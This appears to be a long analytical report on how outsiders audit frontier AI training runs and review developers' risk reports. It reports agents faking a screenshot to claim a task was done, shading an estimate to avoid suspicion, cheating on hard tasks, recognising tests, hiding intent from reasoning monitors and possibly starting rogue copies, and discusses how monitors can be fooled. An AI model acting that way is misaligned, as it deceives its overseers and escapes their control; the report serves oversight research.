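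Suppose the classifier finds the notes mostly in one group of coding tasks, and the checkpoints show that the notes became common soon after the developer added those tasks. An ablation can test whether the tasks were the cause.

The auditor trains the model twice from the last checkpoint before the developer added the suspect tasks. One copy receives the original tasks, and the other receives the same amount of training with ordinary tasks in place of the suspect ones. Both then take the same tests. The first copy is necessary because two runs on identical tasks can turn out somewhat differently. For the same reason, the auditor should repeat the comparison with different random settings if there is enough computing power.

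If only the copy with the suspect tasks writes the notes, those tasks are probably the cause. If both copies write them, the suspect tasks weren't necessary, though they may still have contributed, since several groups of tasks can teach the same habit. It also helps to train a clean model on the suspect tasks, but this shows only that they can produce the behaviour, not that they were its root cause.

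Repeating even part of a frontier run may cost more than a developer will spend on an audit. A smaller model is cheaper to retrain but may not be capable enough to learn the behaviour. The best compromise is probably to retrain the real model on a short segment around when the behaviour appeared. This requires the developer to have kept the checkpoint, the tasks, and the optimiser's state (running averages that determine the size of each update), which can take up more space than the model.

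Nobody knows how often these methods would find a problem in a real run. One way to estimate this is to train a model with a known flaw and see whether auditors can find it without being told what it is. In 2025, Anthropic had teams audit a model with a hidden objective. Giving the teams in such an exercise different records can also show which records matter most. But auditors in these exercises know there is something to find. In a real run, auditors have to decide when to stop looking, and a problem may come from several weak influences instead of one deliberate flaw.

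### Checking that the records are genuine

All of this assumes that the developer has handed over the real records. A developer could leave out an embarrassing group of tasks, or its staff could lose track of one. In 2023, researchers developed "proof-of-training-data", a way to check a claim about what data a model was trained on by re-running parts of its training.

The developer first commits to its records by giving the auditor a hash of each checkpoint and of the data and code used between one checkpoint and the next. The auditor then picks some of the segments between checkpoints at random. For each segment, the auditor starts from the checkpoint at its beginning, repeats the training on the declared data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the developer left out data that changed the model, the two won't match. The last checkpoint also has to be the model the developer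 released, or the auditor may be checking the wrong run.

Finding a small omission this way takes a lot of compute. If a run has 1,000 segments and the developer misreported 100 of them, the auditor has to re-run about 30 to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the misreported segments. If the developer misreported only ten, the auditor has to re-run about 260, or over a quarter of the training.

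The match is also never perfect. Processors that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results because of rounding, and these differences grow during training. The auditor has to allow for some mismatch, and a dishonest developer could hide a small change inside that allowance.

Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because the model generates much of its own training data, in the form of transcripts. Regenerating them exactly is hard because sampling is random and every tool would have to respond as it did before. The auditor can instead rerun the training updates on the recorded transcripts and scores, and check that they produce the next checkpoint. A match confirms that the model was trained on those transcripts, but not that it generated them. To test that, the auditor can calculate how probable the recorded text was under the checkpoint that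 supposedly produced it. The auditor also has to read the scorer code, because even a perfect match doesn't show that the scores were sensible.

### When scorers read the reasoning

An auditor should ask what the scorers could see. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" didn't stop most of its misbehaviour but did make it hide its intent, so OpenAI recommended against strong training pressure on the chain of thought. A scorer can apply such pressure by accident. If it can read the reasoning and marks an attempt down for mentioning a plan to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning the plan, which would deprive monitors and investigators of some of their best evidence.

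Both OpenAI and Anthropic have mistakenly let scorers read models' chains of thought during training. At Anthropic, this affected 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI built a system to detect the problem, scanned its earlier training runs and found that several recent models were affected. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected scorer rated 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI investigated, concluded that the effects were probably small, and showed Redwood Research an early draft of its findings.

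OpenAI had compared a scorer that could read the models' reasoning with one that couldn't. The two scorers agreed about as often as two that couldn't read the reasoning and had slightly different prompts. OpenAI had also measured how well a monitor could detect misbehaviour from the reasoning, and this stayed fairly constant during the affected training. As a check, OpenAI reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found this measure unaffected, but it didn't rerun the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

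Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI, but pointed out that these tests could detect only a large effect. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the scorer marked down only those. The average score would hardly change, but the model could still learn to stop mentioning it. OpenAI staff told Redwood they thought this unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

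Redwood calculates that this scenario involves 1.5 in every 10,000 attempts in the run, but 0.1% of 1.5% is 1.5 in 100,000, a tenth of that figure. Redwood argues that even 1.5 in 10,000 attempts in OpenAI's run could be more training than researchers have used in almost any study of how quickly reasoning becomes unreliable. The smaller figure weakens this argument, but the argument may still hold, since only OpenAI knows how large the run was.

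An auditor with the right records could test the scenario directly. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one such attempt, the auditor would need a random sample of about 200,000 transcripts from the whole run. But the auditor could use the scorer logs to sample only attempts the affected scorer rated. The rate among those is one in 1,000, so about 3,000 transcripts would be enough. They should come from the beginning of the affected period, because by the end the model might have learned to leave the thought out.

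Redwood also asked for the average difference between scores given with and without access to the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. OpenAI could have calculated this figure from its own data, and it would show how much of the training signal could have come from the chain of thought. OpenAI treats the size of its training runs as commercially sensitive, but an auditor on its premises could use that size in the calculation and publish only the conclusion.

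Redwood said OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the additional worry the mistake had caused, and put the chance that the models had learned to suppress signs of misalignment at perhaps 3%. These are one reviewer's judgments, and they depend on OpenAI's honesty. Redwood writes that the evidence would look very reasonable to a reader who assumes the best about what OpenAI left out, but would not convince one who suspects it of selecting favourable results. Redwood worked from a draft and conversations with staff. To convince a sceptical reader, a reviewer would need to have seen the transcripts and the scorer logs.

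Even so, the review improved what the public learned. Redwood at first struggled to judge several key claims, and OpenAI then added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing. A developer could, at very little cost, ask for such a review of every training fault it discloses.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Auditors can judge whether a developer followed its rules only if the rules are specific enough that a violation would be clear. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy" in a given context. Developers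 of other safety-critical systems have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

A safety case for GPT-5.6 Sol's notes might claim that further training won't teach the model to conceal mistakes. It could support this with two narrower claims, that no scorer rewards concealment and that the developer would notice if the model began to conceal things anyway. Each would need evidence, such as a search of past transcripts or a test of the monitor. A safety case is more useful to an auditor than a list of precautions because it shows which conclusion fails if a piece of evidence is wrong.

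OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, the company's decisions and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes most of the technical measures in the table below, and thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists the rules for approvals and dissents.

| What OpenAI proposes | What an outsider would need to check it |
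|---|---|
| Review training datasets with agents and by hand, and tune scorers to penalise exploits | The results of the reviews, a list of tasks removed or kept, every version of the scorers, the auditor's own sample of transcripts |
| Stop automated scorers from seeing the chain of thought | Logs of what the scorers received, and a planted violation to see whether the company's checks find it |
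| Track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further work | The thresholds, the dates when staff set them, all measurements including failed ones |
| Keep transcripts in write-once storage | A complete index with hashes, access records, the rules for deletion |
| Monitor training live, alert a person on call and pause the run automatically | All alerts and response times, results of staged attacks |
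| Get approval from senior leaders and record dissents | The signed decisions, the dissents, the evidence the leaders had on that date |

Dates matter in several of these rows because they show whether staff raised a threshold after seeing a bad result, or whether leaders gave approval before they received the evidence. A threshold or approval means little if either happened.

Some of these records should already exist. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it monitors all reinforcement learning that involves tools for models at least as capable as Sol. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert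 is false, the responsible teams are expected to pause the activity. An auditor could run a classifier over a sample of transcripts from the same training and check how many of the confirmed problems it finds had also triggered an alert, and whether anyone had paused the run.

The guidelines have important gaps as an outside check. They cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply once employees or customers use the model. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. That is honest, but an aspiration sets no requirement that the company could breach. A run needs approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, all of whom work for the company. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff.

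thezvi also wants a misalignment incident to include any attempt, even one that a safeguard stopped or that the model abandoned. This would help an auditor a great deal. If agents try to leave their sandbox 500 times and succeed once, a developer that records only the success has lost most of the evidence about what its training has produced. Attempts are also cheaper to learn from, since nobody outside the company has suffered any damage.

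According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. An outsider could check whether the reviews happened on time, but would need the underlying evidence to judge whether the company was right to proceed.

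### The audits now planned

No outside assessor appears to have published a completed audit of a frontier training run. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let METR and Apollo Research each do part of such an audit.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. thezvi quotes OpenAI as promising access to relevant checkpoints, transcripts from training and evaluations, and monitoring records for that run. METR can decide what to look for within those limits. With this access, METR should be able to tell whether the model misbehaved and roughly when the misbehaviour started. If the transcripts include scores for every attempt at a task, METR could also see whether training favoured the misbehaviour.

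But the list doesn't mention scorer code, without which it would be hard to establish what the scorers could read. In October, METR had proposed access comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have, including training code and the company's simulation tools, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower than what METR proposed.

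Apollo will test the claim that training "did not incentivize subversion", meaning it gave the model no reason to work covertly against its developer. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which cites TechCrunch, reports that Apollo will get relevant code and datasets, as well as reinforcement learning transcripts with the available reasoning and rewards, and will be able to query intermediate checkpoints. This access provides most of what such an audit needs, but it covers only agreed models, claims and periods, and OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. A training run could also pass a test for subversion even if it taught the model to cheat openly.

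Neither description mentions retraining, so both assessors may find a likely cause without being able to confirm it. Apollo also has to show that something didn't happen, which sampling can never fully do. If it read 30,000 random transcripts and found no case in which training rewarded subversion, it could say with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 10,000. A run of 200 million transcripts could still contain almost 20,000 cases at that rate.

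## Reviewing Anthropic's own risk reports

Apollo's task at OpenAI will be to test a claim that the developer makes about its own training. METR has done a broader version of this at Anthropic since 2025. Anthropic writes a report arguing that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, and METR goes through the argument claim by claim, using both published evidence and material that Anthropic shares in confidence. (METR leaves the chapters on chemical and biological weapons to others, such as SecureBio.)

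For each main claim, METR asks whether Anthropic has presented enough evidence, whether the reasoning is sound, and whether METR agrees. It asks these questions separately because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. It also grades its objections as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the main conclusion, a significant issue casts real doubt on a claim but does not overturn the conclusion, and a critical issue would make METR reject the conclusion. METR raised no critical issues in its first three reviews, though it came close in May 2026.

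### The pilot of 2025

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They wrote the report as practice for duties Anthropic might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. They examined nine ways sabotage could happen, such as planting flaws in code or corrupting the training data of later models. They also argued that sabotage was unlikely in general because Opus 4 was unreliable on long tasks, bad at hiding what it did, and unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

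METR worked on its review for about ten weeks. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal team, samples from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to rule out dangerous autonomy. METR also listed the assumptions its judgment would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. For example, it asked whether its access to the model was good enough to match the best performance Anthropic had seen internally.

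METR then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers and so couldn't simply repeat them. Anthropic agreed and called for volunteers, but METR had completed only one interview when it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's answers. One interview is a weak check, but the method is good and would take little effort to repeat with ten people.

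The checklist led to the pilot's most useful discovery. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the models' chains of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Its staff had presumably believed their first answer. METR had no access to the training records, so it couldn't have found this alone, but Anthropic might not have looked again if METR hadn't asked.

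Anthropic also asked METR to judge its redactions. METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions of the report and found the cuts small, correctly marked and reasonable. It recommended summarising one removed passage, about how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. Anthropic then added a description of what it had shared. METR couldn't verify the underlying estimates.

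An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version lists three significant and nine minor issues, some of them new, so more than half of the original objections were gone. A company can sometimes meet an objection by making its claim more modest, so a falling count doesn't necessarily mean better evidence. METR's main remaining concern was that Opus 4 might recognise tests and behave well in them without writing anything about it. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because the model's abilities were so limited.

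### Private answers about Opus 4.6

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model. Anthropic shared the report with its five redacted passages restored, along with a draft of the internal review, and answered more than two dozen written questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible.

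METR had two major objections. It thought Anthropic's alignment tests might be weaker than they looked, because the model could have recognised them as tests and because it still cheated on some tasks. It also thought Anthropic had given little evidence of what the model couldn't do. METR marked its agreement as "uncertain" on one of the report's four general claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

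Some of Anthropic's private answers reassured METR. Anthropic had scanned its reinforcement learning tasks for incentives to seek power, and METR thought the report gave too little information about the scan. Anthropic then shared more results and disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, which staff had given a basic check by hand. METR reduced its objection from significant to minor.

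In another answer, Anthropic told METR that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught. This seems reasonable, because a reviewer who reads only results has to take the quality of the experiments largely on trust, and Anthropic had found a mistake in one of them.

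Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March. METR reviewed both versions and recommended that readers use its review of the original. Publishing both reviews is good practice. If METR had reviewed only the corrected text, readers couldn't have seen how well Anthropic argued before an outsider pointed out the flaws.

### A survey of 16 employees

METR's next review covered a different danger, that a model could take over research and development and so advance AI or another risky field very quickly. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe in this way was very low. METR began its review on 6 March and published it on 8 May. Anthropic gave METR a supplement with an internal review, some results from monitoring the pace of AI research, and the questions from a staff survey. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the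 Anthropic Risk Report* examines Anthropic's argument, which rests on three claims.

| Anthropic's claim | Anthropic's evidence | METR's objection | Revision METR expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 can't fully automate AI research | Mainly a survey of 16 staff | The answers were too coarse, and the wording and follow-up may have biased them | Correct the account of one person's answer; add the word "modest" |
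| AI research is an early proxy for other fields | No explicit argument | Probably true, but Anthropic should compare the fields | None |
| If a model can't fully automate research, the risk is low | No separate evidence | AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it | None |

Anthropic relied on a survey because Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the company's autonomy tests that they no longer showed the model's limits. The key question was whether, with modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%. Anthropic could have reported the same result even if all 16 staff surveyed had put the chance at 45%.

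Five of the 16 initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no particular reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

A company can bias a staff survey by following up only on alarming answers, even if it pressures no one to change their answer. Suppose four people misread a question, and two of their answers make the model look more capable than they believe it is, while the other two make it look less capable. If the company contacts only the two who gave the alarming answers, it corrects their mistakes and leaves the other two, so the final result understates how capable staff think the model is.

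Anthropic's report stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. The correction changes little about the risk, but no reader of the public report could have found the mistake.

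The other correction METR expected was also about wording. Staff had considered only modest improvements to scaffolding, but Anthropic left out "modest" when it reported the result, so it appeared to have ruled out more than its staff had been asked about. Assuming Anthropic would make both corrections, METR wrote an updated review and again recommended its review of the original.

Neither correction deals with the more important objections. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, using neutral wording and asking more people. It treated the small sample as a minor problem, which makes sense. Surveying 1,000 employees would show more precisely what they believe, but not whether they are right. METR's own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people judge such things well.

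The last claim in the table would be a weak point even if the survey were perfect. METR described a case in which AI systems write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose only the overall direction. Such a company wouldn't have fully automated its research, but it might still advance fast enough to create the danger that worried Anthropic.

METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate, and that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on that evidence alone. It still accepted that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had credibly reported, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research. METR was right to judge the report's evidence separately from the risk. But evidence from public use isn't available when a company decides whether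 to release a model, and it never becomes available for a model that is never released.

### Two reviews of the August report

Anthropic's next report, published on 14 August, covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, and raised the company's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. The misalignment argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims, one of which is that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

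METR reviewed two sections of this report with very different access. For the misalignment section, it had only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after receiving Anthropic's comments. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

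For the section on automated research, METR could also draw on eleven weeks its staff spent working inside Anthropic, with access to internal data and employee interviews. Anthropic had written that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also thought the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

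METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025. This doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's statement, because Anthropic compared its research with what it would be without AI, while METR compared the company's progress with its earlier progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the increase. If so, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate, and AI would be speeding it up by a factor of about 1.7. But METR wouldn't be surprised if progress were three times as fast as before, and the same calculation would then give a factor of 2.1. METR's estimate also describes October, and progress may have been slower in July.

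Still, METR's objection from May had become the main issue within six months. Anthropic's research was speeding up even though it wasn't fully automated.

The public can check less of this review than of the earlier ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which contains the evidence behind the review, discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis. His concern about rivals is reasonable, since faster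 competitors would add to the danger METR was measuring. But readers have to trust METR's judgment much more than they did in 2025, when the redactions were small and METR thought few of them mattered.

### Agreeing with a claim and testing it

Anthropic decides what its reviewers receive. In its policy, it says only that it will "work towards a practice of" outside review, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the August report but hadn't when thezvi commented on the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR can ask for more material, and Anthropic has often provided it, but reviewers can't request documents they don't know about.

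Careful reading can reveal a missing step in an argument, a badly worded survey or a conclusion that goes beyond its evidence, but it can't show whether a safeguard works. In its March review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the model's limits, together with the company's security and monitoring, would make ambitious harmful actions very difficult. Two weeks later, METR announced the vulnerabilities it had found in a three-week test of those security and monitoring systems. They don't refute the claim, which also depended on the model's limits, but nobody would have found them by reading the report.

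METR's ratings don't show this difference. "Agree" can mean that METR measured something itself, saw Anthropic's data, or found Anthropic's account believable. METR often explains which in the text, but an extra column in its tables could show the basis for every rating. For the estimates of computation in the pilot report, the entry would have been "not verified".

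## A risk assessment across four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published on 19 May 2026, assessed what harm the AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have done between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR wrote the risk argument itself, whereas its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports start from an argument that Anthropic has written. According to The Decoder, METR calls the report the first cross-industry assessment of misalignment risks from agents that companies use internally.

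### Why assess a company instead of a model

Testing before release works well for products that mainly endanger their customers. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* gives the examples of crash tests for cars, choking tests for toys and clinical trials for medical devices. But an AI developer can use a new model on its own code and research as soon as training ends. An agent could do damage inside the company months before the public release, and the developer may never release the model.

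A test before release can miss a period when the company is already using the model internally, as with Anthropic's recent models. Anthropic finished training one model in July 2026, another in August or September, and a third in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* All three were still unreleased in early November but were already speeding up Anthropic's research.

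METR's *Progress Report* (2025) set out the alternative of assessing each company regularly and combining the results into a public assessment of the industry. An assessor can then consider all of a company's models together with the permissions its agents have and the safeguards around them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that this breadth, along with deeper access, let METR put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

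But a periodic assessment can go out of date quickly. METR published nine weeks after its assessment window closed, and a model that finished training on 17 March would have fallen outside the window. If a company finished models as quickly as Anthropic did that summer and autumn, it could produce five or more between two assessments eight months apart. A company could reduce this problem by telling the assessor whenever it starts using a much stronger model internally.

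### From model tests to a public report

The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on structuring the pilot and negotiating the agreements. The agreements gave the companies a lot of control over the early stages and much less over the final text.

| Stage | What METR did | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model tests | Tested the most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought | Withdraw silently |
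| Questions | Collected non-public information about the models' abilities, how the company used and monitored AI, and its pace of progress | Withdraw silently |
| Private report | Wrote a separate report for each company | Withdraw silently |
| Approval | Asked which non-public facts it could publish | Remove or anonymise facts about itself, or withdraw silently before approving any |
| Public report | Wrote the report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication | Comment on the draft, but not block it |

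METR made minor edits to the public report in response to comments. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish an evaluation, so the new terms were an improvement. Suppose a company's agents could read its password files and the company refused to let METR disclose this. Under the new terms, METR could still report that agents had an opportunity to do harm, but readers would have to take part of the reasoning on trust. Under those earlier agreements, the company could have blocked the conclusion too.

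### Means, motive and opportunity

The report is about "rogue deployments", which METR defines as sets of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For example, an agent with access to a company's computers might start ten copies of itself and label them as part of someone else's project. METR assessed whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, and how well it could withstand the company's attempts to find it and shut it down.

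To assess means, METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It also considered what companies reported about their use of agents. METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, an agent has to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code, though it can presumably test its version against the original as it goes. Agents did much worse at tasks that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

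METR assessed motive mainly from incidents. It drew on public documents, private reports by the companies and its own tests to document 44 cases in which agents had knowingly overreached, deceived people or both. In one case, an agent made a fake screenshot of a web app and presented it as proof that it had finished its task, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter. Another agent accidentally saw the correct answer to a question and then widened the margin of error on its own estimate so the result wouldn't look "implausibly tight". An analysis of that model's internals found active features associated with strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion, which makes an innocent explanation harder to believe than it would be from the answer alone.

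METR reports that at least 16% of apparently successful runs on its hardest tasks involved cheating. If 50 out of 100 attempts appeared to succeed, at least eight of those would be cheats, so the real success rate would be at most 42%. The figure doesn't count agents that tried to cheat and failed, and it doesn't show how often agents cheat in everyday work, which is usually easier than these tasks.

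METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the task or appear to complete it. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment and to benchmarks that try to measure a model's inclinations, which seems sensible because models may recognise such tests. METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios. But an agent could start a small rogue deployment without seeking power, for example by launching extra copies of itself to meet a deadline.

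Agents also had considerable opportunity. They often had permissions comparable to those of human employees, and METR knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of agents. METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions, but that its quality varied and it could be disabled or fooled.

METR concluded overall that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though it did not report that any had done so. It didn't think they could have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected this to change, and warned that the risk "could increase rapidly", in a line from the report quoted in Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*.

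The reassuring part of this conclusion depends mainly on what the agents couldn't yet do, and that can change when a company trains its next model, even if its safeguards stay the same. METR also considered notable absences of evidence. If agents could easily run large secret operations, for instance, someone would probably have found one by now. The lack of such a discovery is reasonable evidence against clumsy attempts but weak evidence against well-hidden ones.

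The attack on Hugging Face two months later fits METR's account of motive, since the agents were mainly trying to make a cheat look legitimate. The attack wasn't a rogue deployment by METR's definition, because OpenAI had started the agents itself, so it doesn't directly test the limits METR set in May.

### What silent withdrawal does to the result

METR says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Companies could read their private reports before deciding whether to stay, and those with bad reports had more reason to leave. If six companies had joined and the two with the weakest safeguards had dropped out, readers would have seen a report on the remaining four, with no way of knowing about the other two. There is no evidence that any company left, but readers can't rule it out.

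This affects some findings more than others. The 44 incidents happened regardless of which other companies took part. If agents at the participating companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, adding a company with worse safeguards wouldn't change that. But the finding that agents couldn't hide a large rogue deployment applies only to the companies METR assessed. To apply it to the whole industry, readers need to know which companies are missing, including those that never joined.

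The option also gave the companies that stayed more leverage. If one had left, it would have faced no public consequences, while METR would have lost a quarter of its participants. METR therefore had a reason to avoid arguments over redactions, and it acknowledges that it had "a relatively high bar" for contesting them. It told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting details that supported its main claims were left out without any note.

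Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators in the Hugging Face case, proposes a demanding standard for such reports in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity. Cotra says outside scientists may have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but should have enough evidence to reach their own view on hard scientific questions without having to trust the evaluator's judgment. Cotra adds that this would make it harder for companies to get away with choosing overly friendly evaluators. The unmarked redactions in the *Frontier Risk Report* fall short of this standard, because readers can't judge how important missing information is if they don't know it's missing.

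METR also admits that its need for good relations with companies influenced the design of the pilot, including the silent withdrawal option, and some of its decisions during it. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little to do with its main assessment. Dropping weak claims is ordinary editing, but it makes a report too favourable if flattering claims are held to a lower standard. Suppose METR were 70% sure that one company restricted its agents' permissions carefully and equally sure that another did so carelessly. If it published only the first claim, readers would get too good an impression of the industry.

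All of these pressures favour the companies, so the report's criticisms deserve more trust than its reassurances. METR may also face some pressure in the other direction, because it depends on donors who presumably worry about AI risk and might have been less impressed by an uneventful result. Its progress report thanks them for their support and calls the assessment "the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date". But the companies, unlike the donors, could remove evidence from the report.

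The newsletter that described the fake screenshot calls on Congress to make such assessments compulsory. Even without a law, METR could name the participants at the start and announce any withdrawal. Some companies might then refuse to join, which is a fair reason to have let companies withdraw silently in a first pilot. That reason is weaker now that four companies have taken part and seen the results published.

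### What the companies' answers can't show

METR tried not to invite "salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety". Its overall conclusion covers all four companies at once, so a reader can't tell whether a rogue deployment would have been much easier to start at one company than at another.

The report shows that agents were doing a lot of work at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic told METR that AI wrote "a large percentage" of its code. Google said AI assistance was involved in almost all work that included writing code, and OpenAI said it was embedded in daily research and development. These answers can't show which company relied on agents most, because Anthropic described a share of code, Google described a share of work, and OpenAI gave no measurement. To compare them, METR would have to ask every company for the same figure, such as the share of accepted code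 changes that agents wrote in a particular week.

Counting incidents by company would be even more misleading. If one company searched 100,000 transcripts and reported 12 incidents, while another searched 5,000 and reported three, the second would have reported a quarter as many incidents but five times as many per transcript searched. If METR ranked companies by the number of incidents they reported, it would also give them a reason to search less.

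METR was therefore right not to rank companies on this evidence, but saying so little about how they differ makes it harder for them to learn from each other. Cotra points out that companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing detailed information privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. None of the four companies can tell from a single conclusion about all of them whose safeguards work better or how to copy them. METR could publish the same basic facts about each company without ranking them, such as whether a person has to approve an agent's riskiest actions.

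### A second round

METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026. In November, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* listed a second exercise that ran from August to October, but those dates match METR's Anthropic-only assessment. There is no public sign that another round with several companies has begun.

The Anthropic exercise was deeper but narrower, covering only the pace of one company's progress and AI's part in it. Its terms clearly gave METR the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. With that disclosure, readers can know where they have to rely on METR's judgment, though they still can't see the missing evidence.

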